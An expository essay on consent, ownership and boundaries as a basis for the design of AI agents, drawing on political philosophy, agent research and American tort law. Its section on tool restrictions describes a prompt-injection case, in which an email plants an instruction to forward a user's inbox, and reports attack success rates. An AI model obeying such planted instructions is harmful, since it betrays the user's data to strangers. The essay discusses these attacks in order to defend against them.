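Nozick would allow some boundary crossings without consent, provided the victim is compensated, when asking is impossible or extremely expensive and the act is not one that people fear. For example, nobody may be able to find out in advance who the victim will be, or the victim may be spending six months in a monastery under a vow of silence. He concedes that he has no precise principle for deciding which crossings to allow.

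### What makes consent valid

In Hohfeld's terms, a person who consents exercises a power. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) builds on this idea and proposes consent as a basis for how software agents treat people. In one example, an agent is about to post a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends, and needs the friends' consent as well as hers.

Theorists disagree about whether consent is a choice in the mind or an act of communication. If it is only a choice, it is hard to see how it could give a new permission to someone who has heard nothing about it. If it is only a communication, it is hard to explain what goes wrong when a person says yes by mistake. Singh combines the two and lists criteria that valid consent should meet. They cover the usual three conditions and add a fourth:

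- *Competence.* The person is mentally fit, is paying attention and meets legal requirements such as a minimum age.
- *Information.* The person's relevant beliefs are true and complete, and whoever is asking has not misled them.
- *Voluntariness.* Nobody has coerced the person, who is also not under the power of whoever is asking.
- *Visibility.* Others can observe that the person has consented.

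Much of what is called consent in computing fails this test. Websites and apps mostly follow the doctrine of notice and choice, which requires a company only to disclose what it will do with people's data and ask them to agree. Users cannot work out how companies will combine and share the data, and they cannot negotiate the terms, so an agent can infer little from a ticked box about what the person agreed to.

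Most of these conditions concern facts about Ben, not his values. The robot has to find out whether he is an adult and whether he understands how heavy the robot is. The information condition is the exception, because what Ben needs to be told depends partly on what he cares about. If he is proud of his lawn, the robot should tell him about the ruts. A cautious agent can avoid having to work out what he cares about by telling him everything that might reasonably matter and letting him decide, but he may then be given so much information that he agrees without reading it.

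### What an outsider has to know

The fourth premise is what makes the approach attractive to a designer, and it resembles an argument about property law by the American scholars Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith. People walking through a parking lot know that they should leave the cars alone, without needing to know who owns each car, what it is for or whether its owner is generous. Merrill and Smith think the law gives owners a general right to exclude largely because outsiders then need so little information. Outsiders have one simple duty, and the owner, who knows most about the thing, decides how to use it. Fennell (2007) reports in *Property and Half-Torts* that a right to exclude protects a wide range of uses that nobody has to specify, while rules that make people pay for damage usually focus on particular uses.

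A register of owners and permissions can be much shorter than a complete account of a person's preferences. Suppose a house contains 20 things, and an agent might leave each one intact or destroy it. A complete account of one person's preferences would have to rank 2²⁰ outcomes, which is more than a million. The register needs 20 entries, plus any conditions the owners attach, such as allowing the chairs to be destroyed only if the table is left intact. Owners can state those conditions when they come up.

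An owner can also decide about things whose value is hard to put into numbers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes the common view that AI systems should be aligned with human preferences. It argues that preferences leave out much of what human values contain, and that a utility function, which puts all outcomes on one scale, neglects the possibility that some values cannot be compared. The flowerpot may have belonged to Ben's mother, and he may have no idea how many dollars or pear trees it is worth to him. He can still tell an agent whether it may move the pot, even if he cannot give it a number for the pot's value.

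### Boundaries in AI alignment

A few AI safety researchers have tried to base safety on something like these borders. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch calls boundaries a missing concept in the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory, the mathematics of how agents with different goals compete and make deals. A utility function can rank every outcome without specifying who should have a say over which parts of it. The outline of the series, *«Boundaries» Sequence*, goes from this gap to problems in AI alignment and then to existential risk. Because some of these steps are better established than others, Critch gave each its own post so that readers could debate them separately.

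Critch is interested in the boundaries of living systems, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin. One of the later posts defines a boundary causally, as a layer that influence between a system and its surroundings has to pass through. An agent could use this definition to work out where Ben's body ends, and perhaps where his household does. It would have more trouble with his flowerpot, which may stand on the sidewalk and have no causal connection to him for months. The pot is Ben's because other people recognize it as his, and an agent would have to learn that from records and customs.

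David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, wants to use boundaries for a more limited purpose, as part of a minimal morality that engineers could state formally. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* contrasts his interest in the boundaries around agents with two other views. Scott Garrabrant thinks of boundaries more as features of the world that keep causes local and events predictable. Critch, according to the page's tentative account, hopes that agents could cooperate safely by finding and following the right "boundary protocol".

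Nozick came to a similar minimum in political philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he later divided ethics into layers and held that a society may enforce only the first, an "ethics of respect" made up of negative rights. An agent built on this plan would have to respect strangers' boundaries but would not have to help them. It is a conjecture that this would be enough for safety. The research program on boundaries offers neither a theory of ownership nor an account of valid consent, so anyone building the garden robot would have to take both from elsewhere.

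### Every action touches someone

*AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers a plainer form of the consent rule. A self-described "super-dummy" about AI asked why a solution would not involve the rule "don't do things to people or their property without their permission". The main reply was that every action affects others. Speaking makes other people hear the words, and even an AI system that only thinks draws a little electricity, which affects the power industry and, through it, people. The same participant added that humans easily tell such effects from harmful ones, but that many differences obvious to humans are extremely hard to state precisely. Another participant objected that people may permit things they do not want. A third thought that individual and property rights were too loosely specified to prevent bad outcomes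 "even in an economy moving at human speeds".

Philosophers had already raised the main objection against Nozick and other followers of John Locke, who held that people have natural rights over their persons and property. Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argues that such theories are too strict about pollution, because nearly everything people do sends something onto other people or their property. He also argues that they may be too lax about risk, because a risk that never materializes damages no one's property. If the garden robot swings the trunk of the apple tree past Ben's head and misses, it is not clear which of Ben's rights it has violated under such a theory.

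*Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (Sobel, 2012) develops the point about pollution with an example in which cars, planes, lawnmowers and toaster factories all release a substance that lands on people's skin without their permission. Its only effect is an annoying itch once a year. If the strength of a right does not depend on the damage, justifying one itch takes as much social good as justifying the taking of someone's spare kidney, and much of the world's economy would have to shut down. *Trivial Rights Infringements* (2016) makes the same objection with a driver who puts a few particles into a neighbor's lungs by pulling out of the driveway. If the neighbor refuses every offer of compensation, the driver has to stay at home. The paper notes that this is not only a problem for libertarians. A designer who adopts a strict consent rule for purely practical reasons also faces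 it.

Asking everyone would not help much. Suppose the dust from the robot's digging reaches 1,000 people, and each has an independent 99% chance of agreeing. The chance that they all agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so Ana would almost certainly never get her shed.

### What the replies cost

The objection doesn't affect the clear cases. Whatever we decide about dust, the robot may not take Ben's flowerpot or change his lock. But the robot also has to be able to start its motor, and every way of allowing this brings back some of the value judgments that the fourth premise was supposed to make unnecessary.

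One way is to ignore effects below a certain size. Nozick considers a single cutoff for all harms, so that an act violates a person's rights if

p · H ≥ v

where p is the probability of the harm, H is its size and v is a fixed value. The difficulty is where to set v. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so v can be no higher than the loss of a penny. But a chance of one in a hundred million of doing $1 million worth of damage also has an expected cost of one cent, and people take risks like that whenever they drive. Nozick could not see a principled place to draw the line.

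Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka, who defend self-ownership from the political left, tried a list of exceptions instead. In their example, someone putting out a dangerous fire accidentally sends a bit of stone flying a hundred yards, and it lightly flicks another person's hand. To avoid calling this a violation, they suggest exempting an act if the chance of crossing someone's boundary is very small, the harm is trivial, nobody could reasonably have foreseen it or the benefit to others is enormous. Sobel replies that if small risks do not count, people may play Russian roulette with a stranger's head as long as the gun has enough chambers, and a state may take people's organs by lottery. If small harms do not count, it is unclear how anyone can own something as minor as a pin.

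Small risks also add up, which matters for software that runs in many copies. Suppose a rule lets an agent impose any risk below one in a million, and a million robots each impose just under that on Ben. The chance that at least one of them injures him is about 63%, though under that rule none has infringed his rights. A designer could cap the total risk to Ben, but then whether one robot may act would depend on what all the others have done.

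*Are There Any Environmental Rights?* (Lercher 2007) defends a right against risks only when people impose them negligently, recklessly or intentionally. This right would allow a careful robot to dig. But deciding whether the robot was careful enough requires weighing the danger against the trouble of avoiding it, and people with different values will weigh them differently.

In his own book, Otsuka protects the body only against people who intentionally use it as a means. This allows people to use toasters, but Sobel thinks it protects far too little. It would let a man blow up his house to build a new one even if he foresaw that the blast would destroy part of his neighbor's body, because he would not be using the neighbor as a means. The same limit on property rights would fail as a rule about side effects. The robot could not take Ben's ladder to reach the apple tree, but it could back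 over his flowerpot, because breaking the pot does not help it do the task.

Compensation looks more promising for pollution. Nozick suggests that a society should allow a polluting activity if those who benefit would be willing to pay enough to cover its costs to everyone else, and that they should then actually pay. For example, airlines might pay to soundproof the houses around an airport, and then pay for any value the houses had still lost. Sobel reads him as accepting more generally that people may cross a border if they compensate the owner, though Nozick also gives reasons for limiting this. One problem is that some owners would refuse any affordable sum. Sobel, who credits Railton with essentially the same point, imagines a man like Howard Hughes, very rich and terrified of contamination. Another problem is that some victims cannot be compensated. A billion people might each accept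 a small payment for a one-in-a-billion risk of death, but one of them can still be expected to die, and no payment will satisfy that person.

This reply raises a further problem for an AI agent. To leave Ben no worse off by his own standards, the agent has to know how much he values his lawn, his quiet and his money relative to one another, which is harder to find out than whether he consents. Ben also loses control over his things, since others may decide what happens to them as long as they compensate him enough.

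Charles Fried, a legal philosopher, proposed a pool of risks that would make the payments unnecessary. In this pool, everyone accepts normal risks from others in return for the liberty to impose such risks on them. Nozick notes that a child who dies of one of these risks never gets that liberty. Sobel reports Railton's objection that people impose very unequal risks on each other. Robots would increase this inequality, because Ana could own a fleet of them while Ben owns none.

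Sobel suggests letting the strength of a right vary with what is at stake. An infringement that does N units of harm might require at least 20N units of social good to justify it. You may then borrow a stranger's tennis racket without asking if you need it to save a life, but you may not take his kidney to save one. Sobel develops the idea further in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*. His proposal seems the most plausible of the philosophical repairs, and it still gives owners much more say than a simple sum of harms and benefits would. But it requires the good minus 20 times the harm to be at least zero, which is close to an impact penalty with a weight β of 20. Basing the penalty on what Ben loses, rather than on what the robot can no longer reach, is an improvement for Ben, but someone has to measure his loss.

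A designer can avoid most of this measuring by adopting the boundaries that people already observe. In most neighborhoods, a robot on the lawn crosses the owner's boundary, but a little dust or the sound of a motor at noon does not. Sobel points out that libertarians cannot easily define property by existing customs, because those customs also treat some redistributive taxation as legitimate. A designer who only wants a robot to behave acceptably does not have this problem. The boundaries still depend on value judgments, but legislators, courts and neighbors have already made them, and the robot can look up the results. The fourth premise then becomes more modest, since the agent has to know boundaries, permissions and local customs but does not have to do the weighing that produced them.

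Customs are based on how quickly and easily people can act, so the forum's remark about human speeds is persuasive here. It is normal for a person to write to a stranger to ask for a favor, but an agent can write to a million strangers in an afternoon, and no settled custom covers that. Someone has to make a new judgment, and until they do, the agent has only the old boundaries to go by.

Implied license, the permission that people give by their conduct, fills some of the gaps. Someone with a path to the front door lets strangers walk up and knock, and a delivery robot can presumably rely on that as much as a courier can. But the agent has to guess what an owner would allow from what owners usually allow, and an explicit refusal ends the license, so implied license doesn't answer Hughes. It is also easy to abuse. Locke inferred that people consent to a government merely by living under it.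 The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose criticism Singh summarizes, replied that this makes consent an empty idea, because people who never agreed end up in the same position as those who did. A robot that took Ben's silence as permission to cross his lawn would likewise put him in the same position as an owner who had agreed.

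## Agents designed around ownership and permission

Designers of agents that respect ownership must decide what an agent may do when no one has given or refused permission. In 2018, one team published a robot that handled anything until someone objected, while another published an agent that left everything alone until someone agreed. Later designs have mostly followed the second approach, and the newest restrict language-model agents that send email and spend money.

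### A robot that learns who owns what

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes software that lets Baxter, a two-armed robot, learn who owns what and which rules to follow from what people tell it. The software stores the probability that each person owns each object, a list of permissions for particular objects, and general rules that forbid actions, such as throwing away anything that somebody owns. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet has an owner, the rule against throwing it away applies with a strength of 0.75, and the robot obeys if that is above a threshold its user has set. The robot may do anything that no rule forbids.

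People can teach the robot by talking to it in ordinary language. Suppose it picks up a mug and someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told the robot that the mug belongs to Casey and that it must leave the mug alone for that reason. The software generalizes from single cases by searching for a rule that covers the forbidden objects and as few of the permitted ones as possible. If someone later permits an object that the rule covers, the software narrows the rule. If nobody has claimed an object, it guesses the owner from the object's position and color and from who handled it last.

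The robot can also reason backward from a prohibition to an owner, using Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) · P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the garden robot thinks there is a 30% chance that a flowerpot is Ben's, and it knows only the rule against throwing away owned things. If someone tells it not to throw the pot away, it becomes certain that the pot is Ben's, because 0.3/0.3 = 1. Now suppose it also knows a rule against throwing away living plants, and there is a 50% chance that the pot contains one. There was a 65% chance that at least one rule protected the pot, so the instruction raises the probability that it is Ben's only to 0.3/0.65, or about 46%.

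A prohibition may instead mean that the robot has missed a rule. Tan and colleagues' robot uses a rough test to choose between the two explanations. It looks for new rules if more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with its current rules. Otherwise, it infers an owner.

They tested the software in a simulation with 20 colored blocks and three people, who owned five blocks each. It had to discover three rules: not to throw away owned blocks, not to pick up the second person's blocks and not to collect red ones. When it knew all the owners and was given the permissions for every block, its rules predicted 99.5% of the permissions correctly. This fell to 94.5% when it was given the permissions for half of the blocks, and to 78.7% for a quarter. When it was only 40% to 80% sure of the owners, the three figures were 88.9%, 84.2% and 76.1%. Assuming that everything is allowed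 would have been correct 58.3% of the time.

In another test, the robot had to throw away every block except those the rules protected, and it learned the rules only from corrections. It averaged 6.3 mistakes in 20 blocks, compared with 15 for a robot that never learns. That is a large improvement, but someone still had to watch the robot and correct its mistakes.

The robot's software doesn't check whether claims of ownership are true, so a user can lie to make it throw away someone else's things. In a video demonstration, a user named Xuan stops the robot from throwing away an object by saying that the object is Xuan's. A second user, Jake, then asks it to throw away the same object, and the robot refuses and apologizes. But when Jake claims to be the sole owner and asks again, the robot throws it away. Current language models would understand the remark about Casey's mug without special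 rule-learning, but an agent that used one would still need a way to check whether such claims are true.

### Asking before changing

Learning from corrections works poorly when the first mistake does serious harm. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that asks before it acts. The agent sorts the features of its surroundings, such as whether a carpet is clean or where a box stands, into those it may change, those that are locked, and those its user has not mentioned, which it also treats as locked. It then computes the best plan under the constraint, rather than a penalty, that every locked feature keeps its starting value throughout.

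In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes require it to move a box, which might contain something fragile, or to open a door. Asking the user about everything would be tedious, so the robot works out the best plan for each combination of possible answers and ignores any feature that none of those plans would change. This leaves the carpet, two boxes and a door to ask about, and rules out a third box and another door.

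The robot may still have more questions than the user has patience for. Zhang and her colleagues therefore assume that it can interrupt once, to ask about at most k features, and they choose the question by minimax regret. The regret of a question is how much worse the robot may end up, in the worst case, than if it had asked a different one:

MR(q) = max [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

Here c is the set of features the user would allow the robot to change, and u(q, c) is the value of the robot's best plan after it asks question q. The maximum is over every alternative question q′ and every possible c. The robot asks the question with the smallest MR.

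Suppose the garden robot needs 12 hours to clear the ground for the shed if it works around everything that Ana has not mentioned. It would need 4 hours if it could fell the pear tree, or 7 if it could dig up a stone path. It can ask Ana about only one of them.

| What Ana would allow | Hours needed after asking about the tree | Hours needed after asking about the path |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 7 |
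| Only felling the tree | 4 | 12 |
| Only digging up the path | 12 | 7 |
| Neither | 12 | 12 |

The robot asks Ana about the tree because that question has the smaller worst-case loss. If she would have given up only the path, the robot loses 5 hours by having asked the wrong question. Asking about the path could lose it 8 hours, if she would have given up only the tree.

This calculation leaves out how likely each answer is. If there is a 10% chance that Ana would sacrifice the tree and a 90% chance that she would sacrifice the path, asking about the tree saves 0.8 hours on average and asking about the path saves 4.5. Under minimax regret, the robot still asks about the tree. That is reasonable if it has no idea what Ana will say, but wasteful if it can make a good guess. Either way, a badly chosen question wastes only time, since the robot leaves the tree standing unless Ana agrees.

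In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, the algorithm found the same questions as an exhaustive search, but faster. A simpler, greedy method did about as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets or nearly all of them, but did worse in between.

The method assumes that the robot has a permitted plan to fall back on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops that assumption. Its robot asks the user about one feature at a time until it finds a permitted plan or proves that there is none, in which case it stops and tells the user. To choose its questions, it needs the probability of each answer.

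In one example, two routes lead to the switch. Both cross the first carpet, then one crosses a second carpet and the other a third. There is a 50% chance that the user will allow the robot on the first carpet and a 60% chance for each of the others. The robot needs 2.24 questions on average if it asks about the second or third carpet first, but 1.7 if it starts with the first, because a refusal there rules out both routes.

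Both versions require a complete model of what the robot's actions will change. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers an agent without one, such as a robot that pushes a box over a rug without knowing that this will dirty it. One of its remedies is for the agent to learn from the user's feedback, which again means that some of the damage happens before the agent learns to avoid it. In both versions, the robot can also ask only one person for permission. If Ben's lawn is on the robot's list of features, Ana can give the robot permission to change it.

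### Writing consent down

An agent that asks Ben about his lawn also has to keep track of what he agreed to. Singh complained in 2022 that AI researchers used the word "consent" without giving agents any way to represent or reason about it. He observed that the literature on consent is mostly about deciding afterward whether someone committed a violation, as a court does, whereas an agent has to work out whether it needs consent before it acts. The research he proposed included ways to verify that agents seek consent when they need it and respect refusals. He also wanted agents to obtain explicit consent in conversation without becoming tedious.

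Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025) carried out part of this program in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*. They give each person sovereignty over certain resources, including their body, goods and knowledge. An agent needs consent if it intends, for a goal it has stated, to take an action that requires or affects someone else's resource. The agent first looks up who holds the resource. It may go ahead if it holds the resource itself or if the holder has already authorized the action. Otherwise it has to ask the holder.

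Each consent is a tuple with five entries:

⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩

A consent has five entries: G, who gives it; R, who receives it; N, the set of norms they have agreed on; g, R's stated goal; and t, the action. Suppose Ben lets the garden robot cross his lawn to take logs to the road. Ben is G, the robot is R, getting the logs to the road is g and crossing the lawn is t. The norms in N include an authorization, which might begin when the grass is dry and expire on Saturday. Because the robot asked for the consent, N also includes its commitment to achieve the goal. Ben could add a prohibition, such as no parking on the grass. Changing any entry makes it a different consent, so permission to carry logs across the lawn does not cover fetching bricks.

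A consent is always in one of seven states:

- *Negotiating.* Ben and the robot are still discussing the terms.
- *Deferred.* They could not agree, and the robot must stay off the lawn.
- *Active.* They have agreed, and the robot may cross on those terms.
- *Unrealised.* Saturday has passed and the robot never crossed.
- *Renegotiate.* One of them has withdrawn or wants other terms.
- *Honoured.* The robot kept to all the terms and got the logs to the road.
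- *Violated.* Someone broke at least one of the terms.

Every state except Negotiating and Active is final. An active consent does not end just because time passes, so Ben's permission still holds while he sleeps. Because an authorization can expire, this model can represent borrowing, which Tan's robot could not.

Apeiron and colleagues apply the model to Tag Suggestions, a Facebook feature that proposed names for the faces in people's photos. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, Facebook allegedly stored biometric data for this feature without users' consent, in violation of an Illinois law. The model treats scanning a photo and storing biometric data from it as separate actions, both prohibited at the start. A user who agrees to scanning to suggest tags lifts only the prohibition on scanning. An agent acting for Facebook that ran the check before storing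 anything would therefore have found that it still had to ask for consent to storage. If the agent insisted on storage and the user refused, the consent would be Deferred, and the agent could not scan the photo either.

The model gives some odd results. If Facebook scans the photo and then suggests no tag, it has broken its commitment, and the consent counts as Violated. If a robot crosses Ben's lawn as agreed but drops the logs just short of the road, the consent ends up in the same state as if the robot had parked on his grass, though Ben would probably mind only the parking. In *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, Apeiron (2025) plans to grade violations by severity and to test the model against people's intuitions in user studies.

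The tuple also omits most of what makes consent valid. The procedure leaves the form of the negotiation open, so nothing records whether Ben was competent or under pressure. It also has the agent decide which goal to state, and that goal may differ from its real one. An agent could obtain consent by misleading Ben, and the record would be the same as if the agent had been honest.

For simplicity, Apeiron and colleagues also assume that each resource has a single holder. This fits their own example poorly, because the model treats the photo as belonging to the user who uploaded it, but it may show the faces of friends, who have their own rights over their biometric data. Apeiron gives the group photo as an example of a case that a later model should handle, where several people must consent and may want different things.

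### Restricting what the agent can do

The designs so far depend on the agent to follow its own rules. Least privilege, an older principle from computer security, does not. It holds that a program should have only the authority it needs for its present job. One way to apply it is capability security, which represents authority as unforgeable tokens that each grant a particular use of a named resource. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the "confused deputy" problem that this solves, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to misuse that authority. For example, if the garden robot carried a master key to the whole street, a stranger could get into Ben's garden by asking the robot to open the gate.

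Someone who holds a permission token can pass on a weaker one but never a stronger one. *AGENTCAP* (2026) applies this rule to language-model agents, with signed tokens that limit the action, resource, intent, lifetime and budget, so an agent that delegates part of its work cannot give the second agent more authority than it has.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the restrictions in a separate program between the agent and its tools. A policy lists which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and Progent blocks all other calls. Writing a policy by hand for each task would be impractical, so a language model writes one from the user's request and proposes changes as the work goes on.

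Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. This requires three more tools, so the language model proposes a wider policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and Progent adopts it automatically. Anything else is an expansion, which needs approval. A solver for logical formulas makes this comparison, so the language model's arguments cannot change the result. Adding the three tools is an expansion. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, limiting messages to that name is a narrowing.

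One of the recent emails might contain a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the language model follows the instruction and proposes to allow outgoing mail, the change would expand the agent's permissions, and the approver can refuse it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant such instructions. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, 70.3% succeeded without it and 3.9% with it. The agents still did their proper tasks about as well. In these tests, the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the AgentDojo policies instead, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer did not need to pay constant attention.

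*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each call an agent makes against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In tests of five small models on customer-service-style tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, and guarded agents made none. If LEANGUARD blocks a call, it can search for a similar one that keeps the user's intent and prove that the policy allows it.

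These systems protect the user better than they protect third parties. Progent assumes that the user's request is benign, and its benchmarks measure whether outsiders can hijack the agent. If the employee whose agent can delete files on a shared drive asked it to delete her colleague's photographs, a policy based on her request would allow it. However, Progent lets other people add standing policies, ranked by priority, and the highest-ranked policy with a rule about a tool call determines whether the call is allowed. A rule from the colleague would therefore protect the photographs only if someone ranked it above the policy that allows the deletion.

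### Why a rule about tools is too coarse

The simplest restriction is a list of the tools an agent may use. *ToolFence* (2026) shows its weakness with a tool for sending money. Once the tool is on the list, the agent can send money to anyone. Many products still ask for permission in roughly this way. As *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) points out, a user who clicks "Always Allow" for an email tool has approved all future emails, regardless of recipient or attachments.

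Rules about arguments are more precise because they can specify the recipient and the amount, but an owner's instructions often leave the agent to work out these details. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) considers the request to send a summary "to my manager". Even an address from a trusted source may be one that the user did not authorize. Other instructions are worded exactly but still unclear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of deleting all the temporary files in a project folder. A rule can identify the files by their extensions, but whether deleting them is safe depends on how the user works.

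Precise limits on a permission can also be lost before they reach the tool. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records these limits but issues a credential that only says the agent may send mail, and the mail service can't recover them. Delegation can also permit more than anyone intended. If an agent that may buy one item delegates to two others, each allowed to buy one, they can buy two items without either exceeding its limit.

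The greatest difficulty with side effects is that two identical calls can have different consequences. The garden robot uses the same command to dig a patch of ground on a dry day as it does just before a storm, but the storm will wash the soil onto Ben's lawn. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which would state what each tool can access, whom it can send data to and what it can change. Someone would have to update a tool's contract whenever the tool changed.

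*Small agents should know what their tools do* tests a simpler version, in which each tool is labeled as compute-only, read, write or destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive because the sender can't take back what the recipients have learned. The researchers trained small models to ask before any destructive call, but this behavior carried over only partly to tools the models had not seen in training.

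Before restricting an agent's authority, designers can also reduce how much it needs. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to write a report, one that processes approved records locally and another that sends a larger set to an outside service. Even when trimmed to its minimum, the second plan needs more access than the first. They propose that the agent look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions and request more only if it finds none. Zhang's robot does something similar when it works around the pear tree and asks Ana whether that is necessary.

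Even an ideal rule would enforce only what somebody has put into words. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges this limit and defines intent by the enforceable content of the request, because the system cannot observe the user's mind. If Ana says "clear the ground" and forgets about the pear tree, no check on the robot's tool calls can reveal that she would miss it.

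### What each design must be told in advance

An agent can follow permissions without understanding people's values only if someone supplies the permissions, and much else besides.

| Design | What someone must supply | What the agent does when nobody has said anything |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | The people it deals with, the properties that rules can mention, and how sure it must be before it obeys a rule | Goes ahead |
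| Zhang and colleagues | A complete model of its surroundings, any features already known to be free or locked, and, in the 2020 version, the probability of each answer | Leaves the thing alone, and may ask its user |
| Apeiron and colleagues | The holder of every resource, the existing prohibitions, and which resource each action affects | Asks the holder |
| Shi and colleagues | The tools and their arguments, a benign request, any standing policies, and someone to approve expansions | Finds the call blocked |

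The holder of each resource may be the hardest of these to supply. A computer usually records who owns a file, but a flowerpot on the sidewalk has no such record. Tan's robot is the only one of the four that tries to find out who owns things, so it seems natural to combine it with the consent model and have the robot learn which owners to ask. But the combined agent, like the robot, would trust whoever spoke last, so after Jake's claim it would ask Jake for permission to throw away Xuan's things.

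## What tort law counts as a wrong or a harm

For an agent to respect permissions, someone must specify what it may not do. A designer might borrow prohibitions from tort law, which courts have developed over centuries, but tort law has no single test for a wrong. Ana may have to pay Ben if her robot crosses his lawn without damaging it, but she usually owes him nothing if it touches his car without leaving a scratch. She also usually owes him nothing if she opens a rival shop and ruins his business. The rules vary by place, and most of those described below are American.

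### Land and movable goods

The Restatement (Second) of Torts summarizes American tort law for judges and lawyers. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. Section 158, which The IT Law Wiki reproduces, makes people liable for intentionally entering land that someone else possesses, "irrespective of whether he thereby causes harm to any legally protected interest". It also covers anyone who intentionally causes a thing to enter, as Ana would if she sent her robot across Ben's lawn. If the robot leaves no mark, Ben may win only nominal damages, a token sum that recognizes the wrong.

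The only intent trespass requires is the intent to be in that place. Someone who walks across a field he honestly believes he owns is traditionally still a trespasser. So an out-of-date map would probably not excuse Ana if her robot drove onto the lawn. If the robot slid there on wet leaves, the entry would be accidental, and she would ordinarily be liable only if someone had been negligent.

The right to keep others out belongs to whoever possesses the land, even if someone else owns it. The American Law Institute's *Trespass to Land and Intent Required for Trespass to Land*, a draft for a newer Restatement, describes trespass as protecting exclusive possession. If Ben rents his house, the robot generally needs his permission, not his landlord's.

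Movable goods, which lawyers call chattels, get less protection. Under section 218 of the Restatement, someone who takes a thing away from its possessor is liable even if they do no further damage. Someone who merely handles or uses it is liable only if they harm its condition, quality or value, deprive the possessor of it for a substantial time, or harm a related legal interest. In a New Hampshire case included in Open Casebook's *Trespass to Chattels*, a dog bit a small girl, and its owners argued that she could not sue because she had been trespassing against the dog. The argument failed because she had pulled the dog's ears without injuring it.

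In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California applied the same rule to computers. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticizing the company's employment practices over 21 months, some of them to as many as 35,000 addresses. Intel told him to stop, but he evaded its filters by sending from different computers. Employees spent time reading and discussing the messages, and technical staff spent time trying to block them. The court held that none of this injured Intel's computers, which had worked as intended, just as an unpleasant letter does not injure a mailbox. It distinguished earlier cases against spammers, whose messages had taken up storage space and slowed the machines down. Intel's claim failed even though it had clearly refused permission and lost working time, because the loss came from what the messages said and not from any effect on its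 property.

Touching someone else's things without harming them can still be a technical trespass. The Restatement lets the possessor use reasonable force to stop it, so Ben may push the robot off his garden chair even though he cannot sue over it. An agent therefore should not treat the absence of damages as permission to use other people's things.

Carrying Ben's flowerpot into Ana's garage is more serious, because it deprives him of the pot. Relative reachability does not penalize this, but Ben could sue even if the pot came back intact. If the robot kept it, he could sue for conversion, a tort whose usual remedy is the property's full value.

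Copying is hard to fit into these rules because it deprives nobody of anything. The law firm Severson & Werson summarizes a later California case in which people complained that others had copied computer files containing their private legal and medical information. Their claim of trespass to chattels failed because the files were undamaged and their holders could still use them. An agent that copied a colleague's private photographs from a shared drive would apparently not commit this tort either. It might still break privacy law or the computer-access laws at issue in Amazon's suit against Perplexity.

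### Accidents, noise and dangerous activities

Most accidents fall under negligence. Ben would have to prove that whoever is responsible for the robot owed him a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the accident, and that he suffered damage. If the robot carelessly swings a tree trunk and narrowly misses his head, he has no claim in negligence, because he suffered no damage.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge should have kept someone aboard. He expressed the test for a breach as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

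B < P · L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose Ben's flowerpot stands on the sidewalk where the robot has to carry its logs. Moving the pot costs 2, the risk of breaking it is 10%, and the loss would be 50. The expected loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is more than 2, so the robot should move the pot. (It would be touching Ben's property without asking, but harmlessly.) If the risk were only 3%, the expected loss would be 1.5, and the robot could leave the pot where it was.

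Even a careful robot will sometimes break things. Suppose moving the pot reduces the risk of breakage to 1%, and Ana could eliminate the remaining risk by paying someone 3 to stand guard. The remaining expected loss is 0.5, so she doesn't have to pay for the guard. If the pot breaks anyway, Ben has suffered harm, but nobody has been negligent, so he bears the loss.

Hand's formula gives Ana's costs and Ben's losses equal weight, but under Sobel's illustrative ratio of 20 to 1, Ana would have to take any precaution that cost less than 100. Courts usually value ordinary goods at their market price, so the robot can estimate L more easily, without being told that the pot belonged to Ben's mother. But the market price leaves out much of what Ben would lose.

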